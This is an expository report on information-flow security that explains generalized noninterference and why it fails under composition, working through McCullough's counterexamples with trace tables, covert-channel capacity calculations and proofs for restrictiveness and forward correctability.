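# Why Information-Flow Security Can Fail When Secure Systems Are Connected

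## Secrecy as a property of a system's possible behaviours

Information-flow security studies what an observer can work out about secret data from the parts of a system they are allowed to see. It goes further than access control, which determines who may open which file, because a program allowed to read a secret file can still copy part of it somewhere public. *Expressing Information Flow Properties* (Kozyri, Chong and Myers, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who does not want her coworkers to learn which groups she has joined on a social network. Hiding her membership list will not protect her if her boss starts seeing broccoli advertisements on the day she joins a group for people who like broccoli.

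Much of the early work came out of military computing, where documents and people have levels such as secret and top-secret. *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes the older Bell–LaPadula model, in which a process may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. Some programs cannot work under those rules. A file server, for example, has to read and write files of every level, so designers exempt it and call it "trusted". They can justify that trust by proving an information-flow property, a mathematical statement about the program's inputs and outputs. The proof rules out certain leaks from the secret side to the public side, even when a malicious program (a Trojan horse) supplies the secret inputs.

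Any large system contains many such programs, and proving each one secure may not be enough to prove the whole secure. In the late 1980s, the security researcher Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy one standard definition of secrecy and still leak information once they are connected. Explaining how this can happen requires exact definitions of a system, of keeping a secret, and of connecting two systems.

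### Noninterference in deterministic systems

The standard starting point is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for a simple kind of machine. The machine has a set of users, a set of states and a set of commands. One function gives the next state for each state, user and command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. Nothing is left to chance, so a sequence of commands *w* fixes what user *u* sees at the end of it. Write that view as *w**ᵤ*. For a group of users *G*, let *p*(*w*) be the sequence *w* with every command from a member of *G* struck out. Then *G* does not interfere with a second group *G′* when

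*w**ᵤ* = *p*(*w*)*ᵤ*  for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*.

The test compares what everyone else sees when the machine runs with the secret users' commands and when it runs without them. Goguen and Meseguer also define a variant for commands instead of users, which they illustrate with a file. If the commands that create, change or delete the file do not interfere with a user, they can never alter what that user reads from it. If the file did not exist at the start, the user will still be told that it does not exist, even after someone has created it.

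Kozyri and colleagues state the modern form as a condition on pairs of runs. If two runs have the same public inputs, they must have the same public outputs. Suppose Alice joins the group and her boss then sees broccoli advertisements. That run alone is no evidence of a leak, because her boss might have seen the same advertisements anyway. Showing a leak requires a second run in which Alice doesn't join and the advertisements don't appear.

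Both forms break down when a system is nondeterministic, that is, when the same inputs can lead to different outputs. Take a machine that ignores its secret input altogether and prints a random digit. Two of its runs are:

- no secret input, public output 0
- no secret input, public output 1

The inputs are the same and the public outputs differ, so the two-run test rejects a machine that leaks nothing. Goguen and Meseguer's equation also fails, because it compares "the" output after *w*, and this machine has no single output after *w*. Nondeterminism is hard to avoid in practice. Concurrent programs produce it, as Brackin and colleagues point out, and so does any specification that leaves a choice open. A definition of secrecy for such systems has to depend on whether a given public observation remains *possible* when the secret inputs change.

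### Events, traces and event systems

A system's possible behaviours can be described as a set of traces. A **trace** is a finite sequence of events that the system can perform, and an **event** is one atomic action, such as receiving a message or printing a digit. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, define an **event system** as a quadruple ⟨*E*, *I*, *O*, *T*⟩, where *E* is the set of events, *I* and *O* are the disjoint sets of input and output events, and *T* is the set of traces. Events in neither *I* nor *O* are internal. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, adds the natural condition that every initial part of a trace is also a trace. For example, if a system can do *a* and then *b*, then *a* alone is also a trace.

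The environment controls a system's inputs, and the system controls everything else. Many authors therefore assume **input totality**, meaning that a system can accept any input at any moment. The assumption also has a security motive, because refusing an input reveals information to whoever sent it. Mantel considers the assumption too restrictive and does not make it.

To model secrecy, we divide the events in *E* into two levels. **High** events are secret, and **low** events are those that an observer without clearance can see. Combining this division with the one between inputs and outputs gives high inputs (*HI*), high outputs (*HO*), low inputs (*LI*) and low outputs (*LO*); *L* stands for all the low events together. Real policies may have many levels, but two are enough for this report, and Zakinthinos and Lee note that the extension to more is straightforward.

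For a trace *t* and a set of events *A*, the **restriction** *t*|*A* is what remains of *t* after deleting every event outside *A*. The low observer of a run *t* sees exactly *t*|*L*.

That observer may know the system's design, and therefore the whole set *T*, but does not know which trace is under way. Zakinthinos and Lee describe how the observer can reason from what is visible. The observer collects all the traces in *T* whose low events match the observation, since one of them must have occurred, and looks at what they have in common. If every trace in the collection contains a certain high input, the observer can deduce that the input took place, and if none does, that it did not. On this view, a system maintains secrecy when the collection is always varied enough to prevent such deductions.

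### Generalized noninterference

How varied is enough? McCullough's answer is **generalized noninterference**, or GNI. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, puts it as a condition on pairs of traces. For any traces *t*₁ and *t*₂ in *T* there must be a trace *t*₃ in *T* such that

*t*₃|*HI* = *t*₁|*HI*  and  *t*₃|*L* = *t*₂|*L*.

For any two runs, the system must have a third run, *t*₃, that combines the high inputs of the first with the low events of the second. Whatever the low observer sees is then compatible with every sequence of high inputs that the system could have received. The formula deliberately places no condition on the high outputs of *t*₃, because high outputs may properly depend on both high and low events. For example, a system that records low activity in a secret audit log does not violate the property, even though its high outputs closely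 follow its low events.

The formula leaves out the order of events. McLean's traces are sequences of clock ticks, with a place for each kind of input and output at every tick, so high inputs and low events can be combined in only one way. In an event system, a high input might come before or after a given low event, so Zakinthinos and Lee require *every* interleaving to be possible. However a sequence of high inputs is shuffled into the low events of a trace, the result must match some trace of the system, ignoring that trace's high outputs.

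McCullough's original definition was stricter. It allowed high outputs to change only *after* the point at which the high input changed. Mantel expresses conditions of this sort through perturbations and corrections. A **perturbation** inserts or deletes a secret event in a trace, usually leaving a sequence that the system cannot perform. A **correction** then adjusts other events to turn the result back into a trace. Let β and α be the parts of a trace before and after some point, let α contain no high inputs, and let *h* be a high input. Strict GNI consists of two requirements:

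- *Deletion.* If β*h*α is a trace, then so is βα′ for some α′.
- *Insertion.* If βα is a trace, then so is β*h*α′ for some α′.

In both cases α′ must have the same low events as α and no high inputs. The first part, β, does not change, so corrections can affect only the events after β.

Strict GNI implies the weaker version, because we can replace the high inputs of any trace with any others by deleting them one at a time, starting with the last, and then inserting the new ones from left to right. Each step applies one of the two rules and leaves the low events unchanged. The converse is false, and a very small system is enough for a counterexample.

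### A system with nine traces

The system has two high outputs, *a* and *b*, one high input, *h*, and two low outputs, *x* and *y*. It begins by showing the high user either *a* or *b*. The high user may then send *h* or stay silent. Finally the system prints a low output. After *a* it prints *x* if the user stayed silent and *y* if the user sent *h*; after *b* it does the reverse. Its complete runs are

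*ax*,  *ahy*,  *by*,  *bhx*

and the unfinished ones are the empty trace, *a*, *b*, *ah* and *bh*. That is the whole of *T*.

There are two possible sequences of high inputs (nothing, or *h*) and three possible low observations (nothing, *x*, or *y*). The weaker version of GNI requires a trace for each of the six combinations.

| High inputs | Low events | A trace with both |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | the empty trace |
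| none | *x* | *ax* |
| none | *y* | *by* |
| *h* | none | *ah* |
| *h* | *x* | *bhx* |
| *h* | *y* | *ahy* |

All six exist, so the system passes. An observer who sees *x* cannot tell whether the high user sent *h*, because the first output works like a cipher key that the observer does not have.

Now apply the strict version to the trace *ax*. Insert *h* after *a*. The result, *ahx*, is not a trace, and the only permitted corrections come after *h*. Nothing placed there helps, since a run that begins with *ah* can only end in *y*. The trace that rescued the weaker version was *bhx*, which changes the output that came *before* the input. The system fails. (It is not input total, as it takes *h* at most once and only in the middle of a run. Letting it accept and ignore *h* at all other times would make the list of traces infinite and leave both verdicts as they are.)

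The strict verdict is better here because a Trojan horse on the high side sees *a* or *b* before it has to act. To make the low observer see *x*, it stays silent after *a* and sends *h* after *b*; to make the observer see *y*, it does the opposite. It can therefore transmit one bit per run without error through a system that satisfies the weaker definition. Even so, McLean works with the weaker definition because it is simpler to handle, as do Zakinthinos and Lee, and all three remark that the difference does not affect the results they prove.

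The same nine traces also show that removing behaviour from a system can create a leak. Suppose an engineer simplifies the system so that it always starts with *a*. Every remaining run was a run of the old system, but the new system fails even weak GNI because no trace combines *h* with *x*, and anyone who sees *y* knows that the high user sent *h*. Secrecy of this kind depends on the whole set of traces, so inspecting runs one at a time cannot establish it.

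GNI is a **possibilistic property**: it concerns which behaviours can occur and ignores how often they do. McLean's 1990 paper *Security Models and Information Flow* describes a system that prints on a low terminal either the previous high input or a random string of characters. Any printed string could have been the random one, so the system satisfies GNI, although it is clearly insecure. McLean also notes that GNI protects only high inputs, and some secrets never arrive as inputs. For example, a generator of cryptographic keys may turn a low-level seed into a high-level key. If it also copied every key to a low channel, it would still satisfy GNI, because there is no high input to protect. McLean's remedy is to count the generating program itself as a high input. Even a system that stands alone can therefore satisfy GNI and still leak secrets.

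### Connecting systems

Two event systems communicate by sharing events. When one system has "send message *m*" as an output and the other has the same event as an input, the event happens in both at the same instant, with no message ever in transit between them. Zakinthinos and Lee define the composite of systems with event sets *E*₁ and *E*₂ and trace sets *T*₁ and *T*₂ as the system whose events are *E* = *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ and whose traces are

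*T* = { *t* ∈ *E*\* : *t*|*E*₁ ∈ *T*₁ and *t*|*E*₂ ∈ *T*₂ },

where *E*\* is the set of all finite sequences of events from *E*. A sequence is a trace of the composite exactly when its restriction to each component's events is a trace of that component. Suppose the first system can do *p* and then send *m*, and the second can receive *m* and then do *q*. The sequence *pmq* is a trace of the composite, because its restrictions are *pm* and *mq*. The sequence *mpq* is not, because the first system never sends *m* before *p*. Each component has a veto over the events it takes part in and no say over the rest.

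The definition also requires that the two systems share no inputs or outputs, and that neither take part in the other's internal events. An output of one system that serves as an input of the other becomes internal to the composite, and Brackin and colleagues treat such events as outputs for security purposes. A correction may therefore adjust a high message between the components, since it is no longer an input that needs protecting.

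The pattern of links matters as much as the components do, and the literature distinguishes four.

In a **product**, the systems share no events, so each exchanges inputs and outputs only with the outside world.

In a **cascade**, information passes from one system to a second but not back. In the plain form, all of the first system's output goes to the second, which has no other input. Mantel also defines a relaxed cascade, which requires only that the first system receive nothing from the second, so both may also communicate with the outside.

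**Feedback** adds a connection from the second system back to the first. McLean describes the first system as a front end and the second as a back end. The front end takes the user's input, sends data to the back end, and uses the reply to produce the output the user sees. The front end therefore takes two steps for every one the user notices.

**Hook-up** is the general case, in which each system may exchange events with the other and with the outside world. McLean shows that it needs no separate theory because it can be built from feedback. He places beside each component a trivial system that copies its input to its output, so that messages can bypass the component, and then applies feedback to the two enlarged systems.

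A property is **composable** if a composite has it whenever all its components do. Without qualification, the word refers to hook-up, though a property may survive product or cascade and fail under feedback. According to McLean, building networks and assembling systems from off-the-shelf products or verified parts depend on being able to reason from components to wholes. Mantel adds that vendors often refuse to reveal how their products work inside, so the buyer may have to rely solely on the property each product satisfies. If that property is composable, an evaluator can check each part once, and an integrator can connect the parts in any arrangement without examining them again.

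The definitions give some reason to doubt that GNI is such a property. GNI requires certain traces to exist, and connecting two systems removes traces, because a run that one component could have performed alone is no longer possible if the other cannot carry out its share of the run.

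## Two secure systems that leak when connected

### An encryption device with one added wire

Consider a small encryption device that runs on a clock. In each cycle it takes one secret bit on each of two high inputs, *H*1 and *H*2, combines them with a random bit *R*, and prints the result on a low output:

*L* = *H*1 ⊕ *H*2 ⊕ *R*

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The random bit is a one-time pad, a key that the device uses only once. Whoever decrypts the message will need the pad, so the device sends a copy of *R* out on a high output, *H*3. The low observer sees only *L*. If nobody chooses *H*1 or *H*2 with knowledge of *R*, *L* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret bits are, so the observer learns nothing.

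Now run a wire from *H*3 back into *H*2. The second input is then always equal to *R*, and since *R* ⊕ *R* = 0,

*L* = *H*1 ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R* = *H*1.

The device now prints its secret input on the low line. The wire alone satisfies GNI trivially, because it copies high messages to a high destination and has no low events.

The order of events explains the leak. For the wire to work within one cycle, the events must come in the order *H*1 in, *R* out, *H*2 in, *L* out. A cycle then has eight possible runs, one for each choice of *H*1, *R* and *H*2. The weaker version of GNI requires a run for each of the eight combinations of *H*1, *H*2 and *L*. The device satisfies it because each combination occurs in exactly one run, the one where *R* = *H*1 ⊕ *H*2 ⊕ *L*.

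The device fails the strict version, which requires everything before the changed input to stay the same. Take the run in which all four bits are 0 and change *H*2 to 1. The device has already sent out *R* = 0, so *L* has to become 1, and no later event can prevent it. (Changing *H*1 causes no trouble, because *R* comes afterwards and can change with it.) This is the same flaw as in the nine-trace system above, with the pad in place of the first high output. A Trojan horse that has read *H*1 and *R* can put any bit *m* on the low line by setting *H*2 = *H*1 ⊕ *R* ⊕ *m*. The claim that the device was secure in isolation depended on *H*2 not being chosen in response to *R*, but the wire sets *H*2 from *R* in every cycle.

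Releasing *R* only after both inputs have arrived repairs the device. It then satisfies strict GNI, because a later change to *R* can offset a change to either input. The wire now delivers each pad one cycle late, so in cycle *t* the low line shows *H*1*ₜ* ⊕ *R**ₜ*₋₁ ⊕ *R**ₜ*. The fresh bit *R**ₜ* hides the other two terms, which removes the leak. Although strict GNI prevents the leak here, McCullough's counterexample shows that it is not composable in general.

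### McCullough's counterexample

The example comes from McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987), and McLean retells it in detail. Two systems, here called A and B, each accept any number of high messages and answer each one with another high message. A message is *pending* from when a system receives it until the system answers it.

The systems differ slightly in how they handle low events:

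- *System A.* A low user may send A the message "cancel". A eventually responds by sending out "cancel" as a low output. If no high message is pending in A at that moment, A may also print "nothing to cancel" for the low user, but it does not have to.
- *System B.* B also accepts "cancel" as a low input but does not send it on. If no high message is pending in B when the "cancel" arrives, B may print "nothing to cancel", and again it does not have to.

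A low observer who sees only A cannot tell whether any high messages came. If A prints "nothing to cancel", the observer knows that no message was pending, but it could be that none ever came or that A had answered them all. If A prints nothing, the observer learns nothing, because A may print nothing at any time.

A meets both requirements of strict GNI, insertion and deletion. If a high message is inserted at any point in a run, A's answer to it can be placed immediately afterwards. The number of pending messages is then the same as in the original run, so every later "nothing to cancel" is still allowed. If a high message is deleted, the first answer that A gives after it can be deleted too. From that answer onwards, the number of pending messages again matches the original. Before that answer, the original run had at least one message pending, so A could not have reported an empty queue,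 and it is still allowed not to report one after the deletion. If no answer follows, the same reasoning covers the rest of the run. Both corrections come after the change and leave the low events unchanged. The argument for B is the same, except that the check is made when "cancel" comes in.

When the two systems are connected, each one's answers go to the other as high inputs, and A's "cancel" goes to B. The outside world can send high messages and "cancel" to A but can't send anything directly to B. It can read what both systems print for the low user.

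Suppose one high message arrives from outside. A answers it, and the answer is a new message for B. B answers that, and the answer is a new message for A. The exchange never finishes of its own accord:

| Event | Pending in A | Pending in B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| High message arrives from outside | 1 | 0 |
| A answers, sending a message to B | 0 | 1 |
| B answers, sending a message to A | 1 | 0 |
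| A answers, sending a message to B | 0 | 1 |

Every answer removes one pending message from one system and adds one to the other at the same time. The total across both systems therefore changes only when a message arrives from outside, which raises it by one. Before any "cancel" has passed, the total equals the number of high messages sent from outside.

A and B share the "cancel" event, so B receives it at the instant A sends it, and both check for pending messages at the same moment. If both then print "nothing to cancel", the total was zero, so the low user knows for certain that no high message entered the composite before the "cancel". GNI requires the same two low outputs to be possible after a high message too. They are not, so the composite violates GNI, even in its weaker form, once the high message has a fixed place before the "cancel".

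McLean points out that the example depends on instantaneous communication. If messages took time to travel, a high message could be in transit when the "cancel" passed. Both systems would then be empty, and both could report "nothing to cancel" even though the message was still in circulation. This would technically satisfy GNI, but it would add little security if messages spent only a thousandth of their time in transit, because two reports of "nothing to cancel" would still be very strong evidence that the high user had been silent.

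### Were the parts leaking all along?

McLean takes seriously the objection that A and B may have been insecure before anyone connected them, since GNI ignores probabilities. Suppose that each system, when nothing is pending, prints "nothing to cancel" half the time. Suppose too that a Trojan horse can block the high user's messages and send its own fast enough that one is sometimes still pending when the "cancel" comes. It signals 0 by blocking all high input, so the low user sees "nothing to cancel" with probability exactly one half. It signals 1 by flooding the system with messages, which lowers that probability. Over many trials the low user can tell the difference. On this view, the connection only widened a channel that each component already had.

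McLean's reply is to make the components faster. If A can answer each message before the Trojan horse can produce another, nothing is ever pending when the "cancel" comes. A then prints "nothing to cancel" half the time whatever the Trojan horse does, and the same is true of B. Each component now has a **capacity** of zero. (The capacity of a channel is the largest average number of bits per use that a sender can get across with an error rate as low as desired.)

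Passing messages faster does not prevent the leak, because a message sent by the Trojan horse is still pending in either A or B when the "cancel" arrives. McLean assumes that A and B are equally likely to hold it. The system holding the message must print nothing, and the other prints "nothing to cancel" half the time. The low user therefore sees the following:

| Which systems print "nothing to cancel" | Trojan horse blocks high input | Trojan horse sends a message |
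|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| A only | 25% | 25% |
| B only | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

The capacity of this channel is easy to calculate. The two middle rows have the same probabilities in both columns, so a report from A alone or from B alone carries no information. These reports occur in half of all runs, whatever the Trojan horse does. In the other half, the low user sees "both" or "neither" with equal probability if the Trojan horse blocked high input, and always sees "neither" if it sent a message. These runs form a Z-channel with crossover probability 1/2, meaning that one of the two signals always arrives correctly and the other is mistaken for it half the time.

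Let *q* be the fraction of these useful runs in which the Trojan horse blocks high input. The outcome "both" then has probability *q*/2. Write *h*(*p*) for the entropy in bits of an event with probability *p*, which measures how uncertain the event is:

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The information that gets through is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the Trojan horse's choice is known. That remainder is one full bit when it blocks and nothing when it sends, so the information per useful run is

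*h*(*q*/2) − *q*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − *q*/2)/(*q*/2) = 4, so *q* = 2/5. The Trojan horse does best to block in 40% of runs and send in 60%. The maximum is then *h*(1/5) − 2/5 = log₂(5/4), or about 0.322 bits. Only half of all runs are useful, so the capacity of the composite is

½ log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.161 bits per use.

McLean gives a figure of about .17, which is slightly too high, but the difference does not affect the argument. Two components with zero capacity, once connected, can leak a secret at roughly one bit every six uses. McLean adds that the leak remains even if the low user can read only one of the two systems. In the table, A prints "nothing to cancel" in 50% of runs when the Trojan horse blocks and in 25% when it sends. By the same kind of calculation, this narrower channel has a capacity of about 0.05 bits per use.

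The reply has a weak point, because A has capacity zero only if its high messages come from something slower than A. That was true of the Trojan horse but not of B, which returns each message as quickly as A can send it. An evaluator who tested A against an equally fast partner would have found the statistical leak. The encryption device had the same kind of gap, since its security proof held only for inputs chosen without seeing the pad. Some later definitions close this gap by requiring secrecy against every possible high-level strategy. McLean's argument still shows that a composite can leak even when each component, measured with its intended users, has no leak at all.

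### A second pair, which leaks a whole bit

Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, present another of McCullough's counterexamples, from 1990. It targets deducibility security, which for event systems amounts to the weaker version of GNI, the one with no condition on order.

The first system, C, receives and sends any number of high messages. At some point it sends the low output "stop", then prints "odd" or "even" depending on whether the number of high messages it had received and sent before "stop" was odd or even. The second system, D, behaves the same way, except that "stop" is an input.

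Each system is secure alone. A high input changes whether the count is even or odd, but an extra high output changes it back, so the low user may see either word after any sequence of high inputs. The extra output can come after the input it offsets, so both systems also satisfy the strict version of GNI on this point.

Connect them so that each one's high outputs are the other's high inputs and C's "stop" goes to D. A message between the two counts once in C and once in D. With no high input from outside, their counts are equal, and they must print the same word. One high message from outside to C adds to C's count alone, and the two words then differ:

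| High messages from outside | Messages between C and D | C prints | D prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | even | even |
| 0 | 3 | odd | odd |
| 1 | 2 | odd | even |
| 1 | 3 | even | odd |

A low user who compares the two words learns whether the number of outside messages was odd or even. A Trojan horse that can act before the "stop" can therefore transmit one bit per run without error by sending one message or none. This leak doesn't depend on any assumption about probabilities, so this pair is better evidence than A and B against the idea that composition merely amplifies a statistical leak. Brackin and colleagues regard the leak as small, but they warn that it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

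They trace the failure to the timing of D's inputs. A high message does no harm if D has time to offset it. But if "stop" arrives immediately after the high message, D has no time to send the extra output, and it prints a different word than it would have printed after "stop" alone. C can avoid this problem because it controls when it sends "stop". D has no such control over its inputs, and neither does B, which may receive a "cancel" immediately after a high message. GNI permits this behaviour because it only requires that *some* run exist in which the extra output comes between the two inputs. McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, which he developed further in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), requires that the high message make no difference even when the second input follows immediately.

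### One system's correction is the other's perturbation

Perturbations and corrections let us trace the failure step by step. In one run of A and B, no high message arrives, the low user sends "cancel", and both systems print "nothing to cancel". We perturb this run by inserting a high message from outside before the "cancel", and try to keep the low events the same.

A has a message pending, so A's part of the run needs a correction. GNI guarantees one, in which A answers the message before the "cancel". This would be enough if A stood alone. In the composite, however, A's answer is a high input to B that was not in B's part of the run, so it perturbs B. GNI guarantees a correction for B as well, in which B answers before the "cancel". That answer is a high input to A, so A now needs a second correction, which perturbs B again. Each correction is legitimate for the system that makes it,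 but creates the need for another. All of them must come before the "cancel", and no finite run can contain them all.

McLean describes the same failure as a difference between two statements. The first is that for every time *i*, there is a run of A and a run of B, each containing a high input and a "nothing to cancel", that agree on all the messages they exchange up to time *i*. The second, which the composite requires, is that a single pair of such runs agrees at *every* time, and no such pair exists. The first statement does not imply the second, because a repair that can always be carried one step further may still never succeed.

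In the encryption device, the corrections form a loop. If *H*1 changes, the device can hide the change by flipping *R*. But the wire carries the flipped bit to *H*2, which is a new perturbation, and the device has to flip *R* back to hide it. As a result, *L* reveals *H*1 whatever the value of *R*.

In McCullough's example, the leak might come from A's messages to B, B's messages back to A, or the output B prints directly for the low user. McLean's results for systems connected in one direction identify the feedback from B to A as the cause. Suppose B's answers go to the high user outside instead of to A. The inserted message still forces A to answer, and A's answer still forces B to answer, but B's answer now leaves the composite as a high output, which GNI allows to change freely. No further corrections are needed after these two, so both systems are empty when the "cancel" passes, and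 both can print "nothing to cancel". McCullough had conjectured that noninterference survives composition whenever there is no feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee proved it before publishing their general theory.

Any connection removes some of the runs that GNI relies on, and feedback removes more. In a one-way connection, B only has to accept what A sends. With a return wire, A must also accept what B sends back, and McLean observes that this second condition severely reduces the number of runs the composite can perform. GNI guarantees that each system can correct its own runs by changing its high outputs, but it doesn't restrict what those outputs can be. When they are also the other system's high inputs, each system's guarantee holds only if the other system's outputs don't change in response.

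## Restrictiveness and forward correctability

McCullough's remedy, **restrictiveness**, rules out systems that need to make a correction between a high input and the next low input. Brackin and colleagues explain this using a system's "low-level state", which consists of the facts about its past that affect what the low user will see in future. If a high input never changes that state, the system needs no time to make a correction before the next low input.

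### A condition on states

McCullough first defined restrictiveness on traces and later on state machines. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) recommends the state-machine form for trusted systems. A state machine has a set of states, one of them initial, and a set of transitions. In each transition, an event takes the machine from one state to another. The same event may lead from one state to any of several others, so the machine can be nondeterministic.

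A state machine is restrictive if it is input total and there is an equivalence relation ≈ on its states, read as "has the same low-level state as", that satisfies two rules. For any equivalent states σ₁ ≈ σ₂:

- *Inputs.* Let β₁ and β₂ be input sequences with the same low events. If β₁ can take the machine from σ₁ to σ₁′, then β₂ can take it from σ₂ to some σ₂′ ≈ σ₁′.
- *Outputs.* If an output sequence γ₁ can take the machine from σ₁ to σ₁′, then some output sequence γ₂ with the same low events can take it from σ₂ to some σ₂′ ≈ σ₁′.

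The first rule implies that high inputs cannot change the low-level state. Let β₁ be a single high input *h* and β₂ the empty sequence. Neither contains low events, so the state after *h* must be equivalent to the state before it.

The output rule lets γ₂ contain extra high outputs, but the input rule does not let the machine produce any output. This difference separates McCullough's systems A and B. We treat two states of the same system as equivalent if they differ only in the number of pending messages, and assume that each system decides whether to print "nothing to cancel" when it checks for pending messages.

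A is restrictive. It makes its check when it *sends* "cancel", which is an output. With nothing pending, it can send "cancel" and go on to print. With one message pending, it can answer the message first and then do the same, which is allowed because the answer is an extra high output. Conversely, anything the low user can see when a message is pending is also possible when none is, since A may always stay silent.

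B is not restrictive, because it makes its check when it *receives* "cancel", which is an input. That input can take B to a state in which it will print if nothing is pending, but not if one message is pending, and the input rule does not let B answer first. No other choice of ≈ helps, because a high input must leave B in an equivalent state.

### The hook-up theorem

McCullough's hook-up theorem states that connecting restrictive machines always produces a restrictive machine. In the proof, a state of the composite is a pair of states, one for each machine, and two pairs are equivalent if their corresponding states are equivalent. Inputs from outside are easy to handle because each machine's own input rule covers the inputs it receives.

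For outputs, call the machines M and N and compare two equivalent states of the composite. Suppose that in the first state M produces an event *e*. The composite must be able to match this from the second state:

1. By M's output rule, M can produce an output sequence γ with the same low events as *e* and finish in a state equivalent to the one it reached by producing *e*.
2. Some events in γ may be messages to N. They may include high messages that N did not receive the first time, or leave out one that it did, but the low messages are the same.
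3. By N's input rule, N can accept these messages and finish in a state equivalent to the one it reached the first time. It sends nothing while doing so.
4. The composite can therefore perform γ, after which both machines are again in equivalent states.

The same argument applies when N produces the event. By induction, the output rule then holds for sequences of any length. Under GNI the proof would fail at step 3, where N might have to send M a high message of its own before the next low input.

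Restrictiveness also implies strict GNI. Inserting or deleting a high input leaves the machine in an equivalent state, and the two rules let us replay the rest of the run one event at a time with the same low events. The theorem therefore rules out McCullough's leak in every network of restrictive machines.

Restrictiveness can hold even for components that nobody has verified. Brackin and colleagues consider an untrusted process that receives messages only from its own level or below and sends them only to its own level or above. Such a process is automatically restrictive if all of its internal state is treated as belonging to its level. An integrator can therefore connect a possible Trojan horse to verified components, as long as something enforces these limits on its messages.

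### Forward correctability

Johnson and Thayer (1988), in *Security and the Composition of Machines*, achieved composability with **forward correctability**, a condition on traces alone. In Mantel's formulation, it consists of strict GNI and two further requirements. Let *h* be a high input, *l* a low input, and α a sequence with no high inputs.

- *Deletion before a low input.* If β*hl*α is a trace, then so is β*l*α′ for some α′.
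- *Insertion before a low input.* If β*l*α is a trace, then so is β*hl*α′ for some α′.

The conditions on α′ are those of strict GNI. The new requirements also forbid any correction between the changed high input and a low input that comes right after it.

We can test A and B against this definition by writing out their traces. The events are:

- *h*: a high message reaches A from outside
- *c*₁: "cancel" reaches A
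- *c*₂: "cancel" passes from A to B
- *r*₁ and *r*₂: A and B, respectively, answer a high message
- *n*₁ and *n*₂: A and B, respectively, print "nothing to cancel"

A's answer *r*₁ is a high input to B, and B's answer *r*₂ is a high input to A. A's low input is *c*₁, and B's is *c*₂.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | *c*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | *c*₂*n*₂ |
| With a high message inserted before the low input (not a trace) | *hc*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | *r*₁*c*₂*n*₂ |
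| Correction that GNI accepts | *hc*₁*r*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | *r*₁*r*₂*c*₂*n*₂ |
| Position of the answer | after the low input | before the low input |
| Acceptable under forward correctability? | yes | no |

A passes this test because it can answer the message in the time between *c*₁ and *c*₂. The same correction works in every trace of A, because A makes no check between *c*₁ and an answer placed immediately after it. Deletions are not a problem either, because the correction used for strict GNI, removing A's next answer, also comes after the low input.

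B fails because it checks for a pending message only when a "cancel" arrives. After *r*₁*c*₂, that check has found a message pending, so *n*₂ cannot occur without another "cancel". B does pass the deletion requirement, since it never has to produce output.

In the second leaky pair, the one that prints "odd" and "even", D fails in the same way. C has no low inputs, so the new requirements do not affect it.

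### Closing the zipper

A small change repairs B. Let B′ behave like B, except that it makes its check at an arbitrary later time instead of when "cancel" arrives. B′ can then answer *r*₁ after *c*₂, and it is forward correctable for the same reasons as A.

Johnson and Thayer prove composability by building a run of the whole system from runs of its parts. Mantel compares the method to closing a zipper whose sides are the two component traces. For example, in the run *c*₁*c*₂*n*₁*n*₂ of A connected to B′, no high message arrives and both systems report an empty queue. We insert *h* at the start and look for a run with the same low events.

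| Step | Composite trace so far | Still to come in A | Still to come in B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert *h*; correct A | *h* | *c*₁*r*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | *c*₂*n*₂ |
| Add *c*₁ | *hc*₁ | *r*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | *c*₂*n*₂ |
| Add *r*₁; correct B′ | *hc*₁*r*₁ | *c*₂*n*₁ | *c*₂*r*₂*n*₂ |
| Add *c*₂ | *hc*₁*r*₁*c*₂ | *n*₁ | *r*₂*n*₂ |
| Add *n*₁ | *hc*₁*r*₁*c*₂*n*₁ | nothing | *r*₂*n*₂ |
| Add *r*₂ | *hc*₁*r*₁*c*₂*n*₁*r*₂ | nothing | *n*₂ |
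| Add *n*₂ | *hc*₁*r*₁*c*₂*n*₁*r*₂*n*₂ | nothing | nothing |

The last row is a run of the composite with the required low events. A still has a message pending at the end, which is allowed. The low user can now see both reports with or without a high message before them, so the leak is gone.

The important row is the third, where the message *r*₁ disturbs B′ just before its low input *c*₂ and forward correctability places the new answer *r*₂ after *c*₂. With the original B, *r*₂ would have to come before *c*₂, and the zipper would stick at *c*₂ in the endless exchange of corrections already described.

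The general proof starts by using the deletion rule to remove all remaining high inputs from both component traces. It then merges the two traces one low event at a time. Suppose the next low event is a message from M to N. We first add N's remaining events before that message. Any high outputs among them are new inputs to M, so we correct the rest of M's trace. We then add M's events before the message. Their high outputs reach N immediately before its low input, so N's corrections all come after the low event, and nothing more has to be added before it. Each low event therefore takes finitely many steps.

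### What the stronger definitions cost

Both properties exclude systems that are safe in some settings. B is safe on its own and at the receiving end of a one-way connection, but it fails both definitions because it would be unsafe if its answers were fed back to A. Both properties are therefore stricter than necessary for a buyer who will never use feedback.

Forward correctability is also stricter than composition requires. Mantel describes a system that accepts a low input only after a high event, either a high input or a high output that the system produces by itself. Suppose the low input immediately follows the high input. If we delete the high input, the only possible repair is to insert the high output before the low input, which forward correctability forbids. The system still satisfies a weaker property that Mantel proves composable.

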